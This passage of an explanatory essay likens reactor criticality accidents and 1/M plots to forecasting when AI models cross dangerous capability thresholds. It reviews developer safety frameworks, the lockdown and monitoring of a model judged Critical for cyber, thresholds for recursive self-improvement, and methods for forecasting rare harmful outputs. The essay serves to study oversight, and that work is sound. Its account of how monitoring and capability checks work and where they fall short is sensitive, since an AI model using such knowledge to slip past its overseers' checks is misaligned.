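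None of these crews was using a 1/M plot to find the critical point, but their cases show how the method could fail. In each case, k rose to 1 while the rods, whose position would have been on the horizontal axis, were not moving. During a startup, cooling between two readings would make the rods look more effective than they were, so the plot would probably predict criticality too early. Cooling after the last reading would be more dangerous, because the reactor could become critical before the rods reached the predicted position. Operators can guard against this by holding temperature and boron steady during the approach. They can also wait for the neutron level to settle and then count twice at the same rod position. If the second count is clearly higher, something other than the rods is adding reactivity.

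When 1/M plots have misled experimenters, the cause has often been an unnoticed change in the arrangement of the parts. In March 1963, researchers at Livermore, in California, were raising a cylinder of enriched uranium in steps into a set of uranium rings surrounded by a beryllium reflector, a layer that sends escaping neutrons back into the core. They took seven multiplication measurements without trouble. After the eighth step, which also appeared normal, the assembly suddenly became highly supercritical, and the uranium melted and burned. Heavy shielding protected everyone nearby. McLaughlin and colleagues report that the cylinder had probably been slightly off centre and lifted one or more of the rings, which then dropped into place. The earlier readings were accurate, but for a looser arrangement than the researchers thought they had.

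Two staff members died in another experiment, at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, although the staff had followed the 1/M procedure correctly. They were measuring how many fuel rods would make a critical core in water at different spacings. The number ranged from 260 rods at 14.4 millimetres apart to 1,790 at 7.2 millimetres. For each spacing, they added a few rods at a time, plotted 1/M and extended the line.

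On 26 May 1971 the experimenters finished with the tightest spacing, and the supervisor ordered the water drained through the fast emergency valve. The rushing water made the plastic base plate sag, and the rods slipped out of the plate that held their upper ends. They fanned apart to a spacing at which far fewer than 1,790 were needed for criticality. Four people were in the room. The plot had given the right number of rods for a spacing of 7.2 millimetres, but that result no longer applied once the rods moved. Only a sturdier structure, or keeping people out of the room while the water drained, would have prevented the deaths.

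### Wrong calculations and skipped steps

On 27 June 1996, operators were restarting WNP-2, a boiling-water reactor in Washington State, by withdrawing control rods in a fixed sequence of numbered steps. Engineers had calculated that the reactor should not become critical before step 11-12, but it became critical at step 8-3, about 40 steps early. The neutron counts showed that the calculation was wrong. Webring (1996) sent the NRC the plant's own investigation in *NRC Inspection Report 96-16, Additional Information*.

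The error came from a new version of the software that calculated the critical position. The program now had two settings for xenon, the neutron-absorbing fission product. The default setting ignored how long the reactor had been shut down, so the program did not account properly for xenon decay. The calculation therefore included too much xenon and overestimated how far the rods had to come out. The vendor's software engineer had recommended the default, and two examples in the manual used it for this kind of calculation.

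The engineers had suspected a problem because the prediction was several steps later than the point where the reactor had last become critical, a larger difference than the night engineer expected. His colleagues spent much of the next day repeating the calculation and got consistent answers, but every run used the same default. An engineer who estimated the effect of xenon separately found that his figure did not fit the program's results and recommended further investigation. Another used a different program, which put criticality somewhat earlier, but the gap was within the usual range of difference between the two programs. The acting supervisor accepted the prediction, partly because three independent runs agreed. The plant's review board later observed that the engineers had concentrated on showing that the calculation was right instead of asking what could be wrong with the program.

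The live readings were better. At about 6:40 a.m., a technical adviser told the supervisors that the reactor was nearly critical. They soon realised how far they were from the calculated minimum and stopped withdrawing rods. They then decided to continue because they wanted to record the readings at criticality, and the written procedure required a shutdown only once the reactor was critical. It became critical at 7:05, and they began reinserting the rods seven minutes later. The board found no safety problem in the startup itself but said that stopping earlier would have been better, and the plant changed the procedure to require this.

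With the xenon setting corrected, the software predicted step 7-1, as did a second program. The board also recommended that the plant look into tools for estimating the distance to criticality from subcritical multiplication. A 1/M plot is one such tool. The crew had apparently been judging the distance from the count rate without formal extrapolation.

Matching errors also caused an accident at Los Alamos on 18 April 1952. Researchers were stacking 8-millimetre-thick discs of enriched uranium in two piles that a machine then brought together by remote control. After tests with nine discs and then ten, two people independently made the same mistake in calculating from the results and concluded that an eleventh disc would be safe. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Criticality Accidents* (1971) lists the case as an error in calculations. When the machine closed the piles, the counters jammed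 and a puff of smoke appeared on the television monitor. The automatic safety system separated the piles, and nobody was hurt.

Nobody had drawn a graph, although the laboratory's rules required one. McLaughlin and colleagues write that a plot of the inverse multiplication "shows clearly" that eleven discs were too many. If the plot is straight and the last disc at least doubled the count rate, one more disc will reach criticality. A graph would probably have caught the mistake because it presents the readings in a different form, whereas a second person doing the same sum can make the same mistake. For the same reason, three runs of one program at WNP-2 were no better than one.

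In other accidents, the staff had skipped the measurements needed for a plot. On 18 May 1967, a team at Los Alamos was working on a mock-up of a compact reactor. They replaced the fuel along its central axis with material that slows neutrons down, to study a flux trap, in which slow neutrons build up in such a region. Normally they would have exchanged the pieces a few at a time, then measured the multiplication at intervals while inserting the core into its reflector. This time they exchanged all the pieces at once, and when they paused during the insertion, they took no measurements.

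They had inferred from an earlier mock-up, which contained different pieces, that the change would make little difference. According to the Atomic Energy Commission, the change added about $10 of reactivity, ten times the gap between critical and prompt critical. The core became supercritical before it was fully inserted, and the safety system dropped it out of the reflector. The incident did no damage and exposed no one to a significant dose.

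Two people at the Kurchatov Institute were less fortunate on 15 February 1971. In an earlier core, staff had found that replacing an iron reflector with a beryllium one added only about 0.8% in reactivity. They then rearranged the fuel to spread neutrons more evenly through the core, and the supervisor assumed that the reflector would still matter little. He had calculations for the new core only with an iron reflector. Replacing it with beryllium in this core added about 10%.

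The supervisor began pumping water into the tank without waiting for the rest of the crew. No neutron source was in place, so there was no steady signal to measure as k rose. He and a visiting scientist were talking beside the tank when they saw a blue glow on the ceiling. The pump kept running after they fled, and the core went through about 50 bursts before someone cut off the electricity. Both men received about 1,500 rem to their feet, enough to injure them. The facility's rules required staff to treat any change that could affect reactivity as a new experiment, put the source in first, and add water in steps, making a new 1/M extrapolation after each one.

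## What in AI corresponds to the fuel, the count rate and the critical point?

Training compute corresponds most closely to fuel, because developers can increase it from one model to the next and more of it generally produces a more capable model. Loss or test scores would correspond to the count rate, and a capability threshold to the critical point. A developer would plot the results of smaller models against their compute and extend the curve to estimate how much compute would produce a model that needs stronger safeguards.

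Turing's atomic pile analogy included no quantity to plot in this way, and the AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not set their thresholds by analogy with a reactor. Comparing AI to a reactor is useful only to the extent that AI has counterparts to the fuel, the count rate and the critical point.

### Six conditions

The 1/M method works because a reactor startup meets six conditions, at least roughly. AI development meets some of them in part.

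| Condition | Reactor startup | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| One controlled variable | Operators move rods or add fuel and hold temperature and boron steady | Partly: developers choose the compute, but they change data, methods and tools at the same time |
| A signal from the process itself | Detectors count neutrons from the chain reaction | Partly: loss measures text prediction, and many tests use stand-ins for the dangerous task |
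| A theory that fixes the endpoint | 1/M is zero at k = 1 | No: people choose where an ability threshold lies |
| A signal that strengthens near the threshold | The count rate doubles when the distance halves | No: scores need not rise faster near the threshold, and they stop at 100% |
| Steps small compared with the remaining distance | Operators estimate the distance and move part of the way | Unknown: developers can limit the step but have no reliable measure of the distance |
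| Time for the signal to settle | The neutron level usually settles within minutes | Partly: training ends, but people may keep finding ways to get more out of the model |

The fixed endpoint matters most, because it lets operators correct their predictions when other conditions fail. Even a plot that bends still reaches zero at k = 1, so predictions improve as the reactor approaches that point. An AI developer whose curve is slightly wrong has no such point to converge on. Only a written definition sets the threshold for the abilities that now concern developers.

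### How developers define their thresholds

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of model capability. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open up new ones. The *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

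OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, without human intervention. A model also qualifies if it can devise new strategies for attacking well-defended targets and carry them out from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal".

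Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons that have "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

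CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if it can replace the scarce expertise that is now the main obstacle to developing them. A team with millions of dollars could then do everything from designing an agent to spreading it. Without the model, and with no AI better than the best of 2023, the same team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

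Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its cyber threshold by expected harm. A model reaches the threshold if it gives enough help with high-impact cyber attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

These definitions are precise enough to guide a discussion, but each contains words such as "significantly", "many" or "severe" that an assessor must interpret. Two competent assessors could accept the same test results and still disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

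Some of the thresholds also depend on things outside the model. If defenders fix flaws faster, the same model may cause less expected harm and find fewer targets it can break into. It could meet the definition of a cyber threshold one year and not the next. Anthropic avoids part of this problem in CB-2 by always comparing against the AI models of 2023.

The threshold definitions also change. Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, and its threshold for automated research in April and July. In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Revising a definition as knowledge improves is sensible, but a forecast made for the old threshold may not apply to the new one.

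### Why no signal marks an ability threshold

In the handbook's startup example, the count rate more than doubled over the last two inches of rod withdrawal, which would have given operators reason to stop even without their graph.

A test score gives no such warning. Suppose a model's score on a set of hacking tasks rises by 5 percentage points each time the developer doubles the training compute, and the developer has set the threshold at 60%. The step from 58% to 63% crosses the threshold but looks the same as the step from 33% to 38%. Plotting the inverse doesn't help, because a score can't exceed 100%, so its inverse can't fall below 1 and never reaches zero.

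In the scaling law given earlier, loss has a natural endpoint, the floor E, but would reach it only with infinite compute. If α is 0.05, halving the gap between the loss and E takes 2²⁰ times as much compute, or about a million times. A model may become able to write dangerous exploits at some point as its loss falls smoothly towards E, but the formula doesn't identify that point.

A developer could get a plot that does reach zero by subtracting each score from the threshold score, but the position of the zero would depend on where the developer had set the threshold. In the example above, suppose a model now scores 50% and experts agree only that serious danger begins between 60% and 80%. The model is then two to six doublings away from serious danger, or 4 to 64 times the current compute. More training runs along the same curve would not reduce this uncertainty, even if the curve were perfectly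 accurate.

Forecasting is still possible. People often extend a trend to a limit they have set themselves, and the result may be good enough if the trend is smooth and the test is a fair stand-in for the danger. But such a forecast relies on how accurate similar curves have been in the past, without a theory of where they must end.

Some stand-ins are closer than others to the ability that concerns evaluators. Letting a model attack real software in an isolated environment comes close. Evaluators can't test CB-1 directly, because that would mean helping someone to make and use a weapon. AI research ability may be the easiest to observe in real use. Google DeepMind notes that outside groups may put more effort into bringing out a model's dangerous abilities than the company does in testing, but it doesn't expect this for AI research. It may therefore use its own rate of progress as evidence,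 which is closer to counting neutrons from the chain reaction.

### Compute is not the only control

A plot of ability against compute is reliable only if other influences on ability stay roughly the same, and at Anthropic they recently changed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports on an 11-week investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR found that since October 2025, an index of benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that this did not come from faster growth in training compute, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

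Suppose the index used to rise 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and compute has kept growing at the same pace. The index would now rise 19 points for every tenfold increase. For a threshold 19 points away, extending the old line would give a requirement of about 80 times the current compute, when 10 times would be enough. The prediction would be nonconservative, for much the same reason as in a reactor whose cooling water gets colder while operators watch only the rods.

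Even with a single control, developers would need to know how far they are from the threshold to choose a safe step. Anthropic tried to specify this distance in its 2023 policy, which called for a sixfold buffer in scale between the models it had tested and the threshold. In October 2024 the company reported that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer. Anthropic (2026) explains on its page of policy updates that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions" and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It thought the risk was minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions later. It then dropped the sixfold figure.

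Anthropic no longer assumes that improvement will be smooth in every area. The section on misaligned models in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of the assessment that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

Google DeepMind still uses a buffer, but without a general figure for its size. It sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its main ones to flag that a model may reach a main threshold before the next full assessment. These can draw on test results, expert opinion and other information, and the company may adjust them or test more often if progress speeds up. An alert threshold can give useful warning, but people choose its level too, so it may be too close to the main threshold if they have misjudged either one.

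### How OpenAI recognised that Astra was Critical

OpenAI's designation of GPT-6 Astra shows how a developer can discover a threshold by testing an existing model. Before Astra, OpenAI rated its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High for cybersecurity. That rating placed Sol below Critical but did not measure how far below.

In early August 2026, OpenAI spent several days evaluating its unreleased model Astra. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, citing test results and expert assessments. It did not mention any forecast from smaller models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported three days later that the finding was preliminary and that tests were continuing. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

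OpenAI acted before it was certain that Astra had crossed the threshold. On 7 August it was already tightening security around the model and monitoring all its agentic uses, including training and evaluation, for risky actions. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements. Treating a possible crossing as a real one is a conservative rule, and here it gave OpenAI more than three weeks of extra protection.

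But the pause also means that some work with Astra had taken place under weaker controls. The framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, so a warning from tests of the finished model, or even of a late version, comes too late for part of that development.

In June 2025, when its models were approaching the High level for biology, OpenAI published the steps it was taking to strengthen safeguards and expand testing. This suggests experts can sometimes see a threshold coming from the general direction of progress, even without a formula for how far away it is.

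### Research feedback as a possible critical point

A model that improves AI research may help to produce a better model, which may improve research further. A slight improvement at hacking does not lead to more improvement in this way. If each advance in research led to another r times as large, the total would follow the same series as the neutrons in a reactor, and r = 1 would correspond to the critical point, k = 1. Of the thresholds that developers now use, only those for AI research come close to marking such a point. It is uncertain whether research actually behaves like this series.

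Anthropic's threshold for automated research is an attempt to define the beginning of this process. Anthropic gives two ways to meet it. One is for its models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which has several parts:

- The company observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate. This means twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and also twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.
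- The doubling is plausibly due in large part to the automation of research or engineering.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The doubling refers to the rate of progress in AI abilities, and doubling researchers' productivity might not achieve it. In Anthropic's example, compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined 9-fold gain. A year at double that rate would bring two years of progress, or a 9 × 9 = 81-fold gain.

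Twice the normal pace is still a level people have chosen. In a reactor, a multiplication of 2 means k is only 0.5, well short of criticality. If research followed the same formula, a doubling caused entirely by feedback would suggest that feedback was strong but not self-sustaining. Anthropic writes that it wants the threshold to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster, and admits that this has been difficult to define.

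One difficulty, which led to the July revision, is that AI might be greatly speeding up research while other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the two effects might continue to cancel. That is reasonable as long as they do. A reactor can also stay subcritical because xenon offsets the withdrawal of the rods, but the xenon later decays, and k rises even if nobody touches the controls.

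Google DeepMind has a comparable threshold, called ML R&D acceleration level 1. A model reaches this level when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. If this definition is taken literally, the company can confirm that a model has reached the level only after the acceleration has begun. Any earlier warning would have to come from the company's alert threshold.

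Anthropic's definition leaves more room for foresight because the company can act on a doubling it expects, as it did in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amendment to the company's prospectus, filed on 10 November, which states that Anthropic had met the threshold on the basis of its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, and judged with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole. Criticality is similarly a property of the whole core rather than of any single fuel element.

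Anthropic may still have been late. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as thinking that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold already looked crossed. Almost four months after 15 July, METR could still only call the crossing plausible, even though it had seen a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data.

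## How accurately can an ability be forecast from smaller models?

The accuracy of a forecast depends largely on whether the smaller models already succeed at the task some of the time. In 2023, OpenAI forecast how often GPT-4 would solve a set of coding problems, using models trained with a thousandth of the compute or less. All of those smaller models could solve the problems occasionally. Forecasting is much harder when the smaller models do no better than chance. A method that researchers tested in 2024 could then predict the appearance of an ability only up to about two to four times the smaller models' training compute.

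Most methods start from loss, because it is easier to forecast than any ability.

### Forecasting loss

To use the scaling law given earlier, L = E + A/C^α, researchers need values for E, A and α. They train several small models, guess a value for the floor E and subtract it from each model's loss. Then they plot the logarithm of what remains against the logarithm of compute. If the guess is good, the points lie on a straight line with a slope of −α. Researchers extend that line to the larger model's compute and add E back to predict its loss.

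OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a curve of this form to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI used the curve to forecast GPT-4's loss on internal code that was not in the training data. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run. OpenAI called the forecast highly accurate but gave no numerical error. It also kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret, so outsiders can't repeat the fit.

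A forecast becomes less certain with every tenfold step beyond the models already trained. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) explains that a small error in α matters more the further the forecast extends, and that estimating the floor adds further uncertainty. Suppose three models with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute have losses of 3.00, 2.70 and 2.46. The table shows the effect of a 0.01 error in the third measurement.

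| Measured loss at 100 units | Estimated floor | Forecast at 1,000 units | Forecast at 1,000,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.45 | 1.20 | 2.24 | 1.80 |
| 2.46 | 1.50 | 2.27 | 1.89 |
| 2.47 | 1.71 | 2.29 | 1.98 |

The error of 0.01 grows to almost 0.03 at ten times the compute of the largest model and to about 0.09 at 10,000 times. Developers can reduce this error by training more models, but they still have to estimate the floor, whereas operators who plot 1/M know in advance that the curve ends at zero.

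A recent test shows how much work it takes to fit a scaling law well. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and tested the laws on models with up to 268 million. Training data grew in step with model size, so the largest test model needed about 60 times as much compute as the largest model used in the fit.

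The forecasts were accurate at that distance, but only after an extensive search for good training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. When the researchers tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and with 256, its forecasts were accurate. Small models are the hardest to tune. About 8% of random combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million.

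Lourie and colleagues also fitted the law several times to independent samples of training runs. The curves agreed near the data but diverged further from it, because their estimated floors differed widely. OpenAI's success in extrapolating much further does not contradict this. A ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute was probably still enough to train models far larger than 34 million parameters, and OpenAI reported one forecast, which may have been better than most.

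### From loss to test scores

OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of problems that ask a model to write short Python functions. The pass rate is the fraction of a model's attempts that work. OpenAI found that, averaged over a group of problems, the negative logarithm of the pass rate roughly followed a power law:

average of −log(pass rate) = a/C^b

where a and b are positive constants. Suppose a model passes 10% of the time on a group of equally hard problems, and a model with ten times the compute passes 20% of the time. The negative logarithm falls from 2.30 to 1.61, or by 30%. If it falls by another 30% with each further tenfold increase, the pass rate rises to 32%, then 46%, then 58%. The last figure is a forecast over a factor of 1,000 in compute, the same distance as OpenAI's.

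OpenAI recorded its forecasts before GPT-4 finished training. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as good for most of the others. On the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

The hardest problems were missing because the method requires every model in the fit to solve every problem at least once in a large number of attempts. OpenAI suspected that the same formula would hold for all the problems but could not measure the very low pass rates on the hardest ones. This is a serious gap for safety, since the abilities that most concern developers are likely to be ones that small models almost never show.

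A trend can also reverse. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, the accuracy of earlier models fell as they got larger, but GPT-4 did well. Extrapolating from the earlier results would have wrongly predicted a further fall. Extrapolation could mislead in the same way for the plutonium mixtures where k rises, falls and rises again.

Other researchers first forecast a larger model's loss from its compute, then convert that loss into a test score using a curve fitted to existing models. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found support for the second step in OpenLLaMA, a family of openly available models. Models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters had similar scores at the same loss. Researchers can therefore fit the curve to copies of one model saved at different points in its training, instead of training a new model for each point on the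 curve.

The second curve is reliable only if the training data stay the same. Snell and colleagues compared two versions of OpenLLaMA that differed only in their data. They measured the loss of both on the same outside text. The second version began to improve on two tests at a higher loss than the first did, so a curve fitted to the first version would have predicted that improvement too late. Developers often change their data between models, so this condition is hard to meet.

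Even without such a change, the second stage often fails. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data on how test performance varies with loss. They found a close fit to a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases, and small changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. The other 61% may still have been predictable, because a relationship can be regular without being linear, but a developer would need to know its shape before training the larger model.

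*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces a difficulty in forecasting multiple-choice scores to the probability that models give to wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 30%. If the three wrong answers have about 23% each, the model picks the correct one and scores 1 on the question. If one wrong answer has 40%, the model picks that instead and scores 0, although the probability of the correct answer is the same. To forecast the score, researchers would also have to forecast how the model divides the remaining probability.

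### How steady progress can look like a jump

A model's score can rise suddenly even when its underlying ability improves steadily. This happens in tasks with many steps, where one mistake causes failure. If a task has 20 steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the task succeeds with probability p²⁰.

| Success rate per step | Success rate for 20 steps | −log(success rate for 20 steps) |
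|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% | 4.46 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 2.11 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 1.03 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 0.20 |

The success rate per step rises by less than a quarter from the first row to the last, while the success rate for the task rises about 70-fold. The effect is stronger in longer tasks. The Interconnects blog post *How scaling changes model behavior* compares language models to chip factories, where a product must survive hundreds or thousands of steps. Raising the reliability of each step from 99.9% to 99.99% increases the share of products that survive 1,000 steps from 37% to about 90%.

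Taking logarithms makes the curve easier to extend. The logarithm of p²⁰ is 20 times the logarithm of p, and when p is close to 1, −log(p) is approximately 1 − p. So

−log(success rate for the task) ≈ 20 × (1 − p)

This has nearly the same form as 1/M = 1 − k. The left side falls in proportion to the failure rate per step, just as 1/M falls in proportion to the distance from criticality.

Suppose the failure rate per step halves with every tenfold increase in compute, and a developer has tested two models with failure rates of 20% and 10%. On a task of 20 steps that must all succeed, the models score 1% and 12%. Extending those scores in a straight line gives 23% for the next model, which uses ten times more compute. The negative natural logarithms of the scores fall from 4.46 to 2.11, and another fall by the same proportion gives 0.99, or a score of 37%. The next model would actually score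 36%, since its failure rate per step would be 5%.

On this graph, however, zero marks perfect reliability rather than a threshold. If the developer's threshold is a 50% success rate, the model crosses it when −log(success rate) falls to 0.69, at a success rate per step of about 96.6%.

The method requires steps that succeed or fail independently. A reader of the Interconnects post pointed out that a 1% error rate could come from random slips, from a few steps that are unusually hard, or from one missing skill that the model needs again and again. The differences can be large. Consider three models that each complete 95% of steps on average:

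- The first makes random mistakes, so it completes 36% of 20-step tasks.
- The second completes every step in 95% of tasks and none in the rest, so it completes 95% of tasks.
- The third always fails at the one step in each task that needs a certain skill, so it completes none.

If the third model's successor learns that skill, the score could go from 0 to 100% while the average success rate per step rises by only five percentage points. Forecasters could not have predicted this jump from the earlier average.

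The number of steps matters too. A model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes 60% of 10-step tasks but only 13% of 40-step tasks. In real work, such as breaking into a computer network, nobody can say exactly how many steps there are. A model may also notice a mistake and try again, so one failed step doesn't necessarily ruin the task.

### Does the model change, or only its score?

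In 2022, Wei and colleagues described tasks on which language models performed at chance until they reached a certain scale and then improved, a pattern they called emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. An exact-match score gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. They argued that a continuous score, such as the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, would show smooth improvement.

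The 20-step example supports Schaeffer and colleagues' argument, since a steady gain at each step produces a sharp rise in an all-or-nothing score. But their explanation doesn't cover every case. Snell and colleagues scored OpenLLaMA by the probability of the correct answer, and on two standard tests the score still stayed flat before rising. They note that two other groups had found similar results. Reviewing the evidence in 2026, Lourie and colleagues concluded that well-chosen scores remove some of the irregular behaviour, but not all of it.

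Models can also change abruptly in how they learn. Zhao and Ren distinguish the effects of scoring from grokking, in which a model fits its training examples long before it can handle new ones. A finer score would not necessarily remove this delay, because the delay is in the learning itself. Other researchers have looked inside models for sudden changes of this kind, hoping to use them as an early sign of a new ability.

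Both explanations are probably right for some abilities. But a smooth measure helps with forecasting only if someone finds it before the jump. Researchers can easily choose a suitable score for a task that large models can already do, because they can check which scores would have predicted the improvement. They can't do this for an ability that no model has yet. A smooth score also doesn't make the jump less dangerous. As Snell and colleagues point out, the outcome that matters to policymakers may itself be all or nothing. For example, an attacker who completes 19 of 20 steps may do no harm.

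### Measuring success rates near zero

Letting a model try a task many times can reveal an early trace of an ability. A model that fails ten times in a row may have no chance of success, or it may succeed once in a thousand attempts. These two cases look the same in an ordinary test but are very different starting points for a forecast.

The number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is about three divided by the success rate, so a rate of one in 10,000 requires about 30,000 attempts. A single success gives only a rough estimate of the rate. Estimating it to within about 10% takes around 100 successes, or a million attempts at the same rate, because random variation follows the same square-root rule as neutron counts. If all the attempts fail, evaluators learn only that the rate is probably below three divided by the number of attempts.

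This resembles a reactor startup with too few neutrons to count, but reactor operators can install a stronger source. AI evaluators have a partial substitute called importance sampling, in which they steer the model towards the behaviour they are looking for so that it appears more often, then correct the estimate for the steering. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies this technique to harmful outputs. It can reduce the number of attempts needed to measure a low rate, but developers still have to work out how the rate will change in a larger model.

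Sampling also works best when answers are easy to check. A computer can run a million short programs to see which ones work, but nobody could test a million plans for a biological weapon by trying them out.

### Fine-tuning a small model to reveal an ability early

Snell and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on a task, meaning trained further on examples of it, begin to improve at a higher loss than models given only a few examples in their instructions. With more fine-tuning examples, even weaker models began to improve. The researchers used this pattern to predict when a larger model would improve without fine-tuning.

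They started with copies of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model from different points in its training. They fine-tuned these copies on different amounts of data and plotted their scores against their loss from the first stage of training. Each amount of data gave a curve with an elbow, flat at first and then rising as loss fell. They then fitted a formula for the position of the elbow:

loss at the elbow = c + a × (log D)^b

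where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and a, b and c are constants. Finally, they reduced D to the handful of examples that a model would normally see in its instructions. The formula then gave the loss at which a model should begin to improve without fine-tuning.

The team checked the predictions against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. The tests covered exam questions in many subjects, school mathematics, common sense and grammar. On all four, the predicted elbow was within 0.1 nats of the true one. (A nat is a unit of loss. Lowering the loss by 0.1 nats means giving the correct next piece of text about 10% more probability, on average.)

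The researchers then removed the most capable copies from the fit to see how early the method would have worked. It could forecast the ability 4.3 times ahead in compute on the exam questions and 3.9 times ahead on mathematics, but only 2.3 times ahead on grammar and 1.9 times on common sense. On mathematics, one prediction failed although an earlier one, from weaker models, had succeeded, which the researchers attributed to noise.

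These leads are short. If each new model used ten times as much compute as the last, even a fourfold lead would not reach the next model. The team contrasted its result with OpenAI's coding forecast, which spanned a factor of 1,000 but relied on smaller models that could already do the task.

The accepted error of 0.1 nats can also mean a large error in model size. Snell and colleagues used Meta's LLaMA 2 models to predict when that family would begin to solve the problems in APPS, a difficult coding test. The largest model had 70 billion parameters and solved 0.16% of them. The method put the elbow about 0.15 nats below that model's loss, at around 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. If loss falls by the same amount with each doubling in size, an error of 0.1 nats on that curve would correspond to a factor of nearly three in size. Loss probably fell faster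 at the smaller sizes in the main tests, so the same error would have meant a smaller error in size there. No LLaMA 2 model of the predicted size exists, so nobody has been able to check the forecast.

It is uncertain how well the method would work for dangerous abilities. The most informative fine-tuning runs typically used a few hundred examples, and a developer might struggle to collect that many examples of successful attacks on critical infrastructure, or consider them too dangerous to collect. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may be less effective for tasks that combine many skills, such as those AI agents carry out. They do not know why fine-tuning moves the elbow. It may speed up a real change inside the model, or bring out an ability the model already had.

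### Forecasting one model over many more uses

A model can also become more dangerous simply because more people use it. A developer may test it on a thousand requests before release, while users send it billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a much smaller test to estimate how bad the worst request in a large deployment will be.

Jones and colleagues measure the probability that a model responds to each request with a certain behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. This probability is very low for most requests but much higher for a few, and a larger deployment is likely to include more extreme cases. They found that the negative logarithm of the highest probability tends to follow a power law in the number of requests.

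Suppose the worst of 100 requests produces the behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10⁴, and the worst of 1,000 with a probability of 1 in 10³. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase in requests, it reaches 2.25 at 10,000 requests and about 1.7 at 100,000. The worst of the 100,000 requests would then produce the behaviour about once in 50 attempts, although no request in the original test did so more than once in 1,000.

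The team fits a line to the ten highest probabilities in the test. They tried the method on four Anthropic models with requests for information about 19 chemical and biological substances, using tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecast erred on the unsafe side, by being too low, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests.

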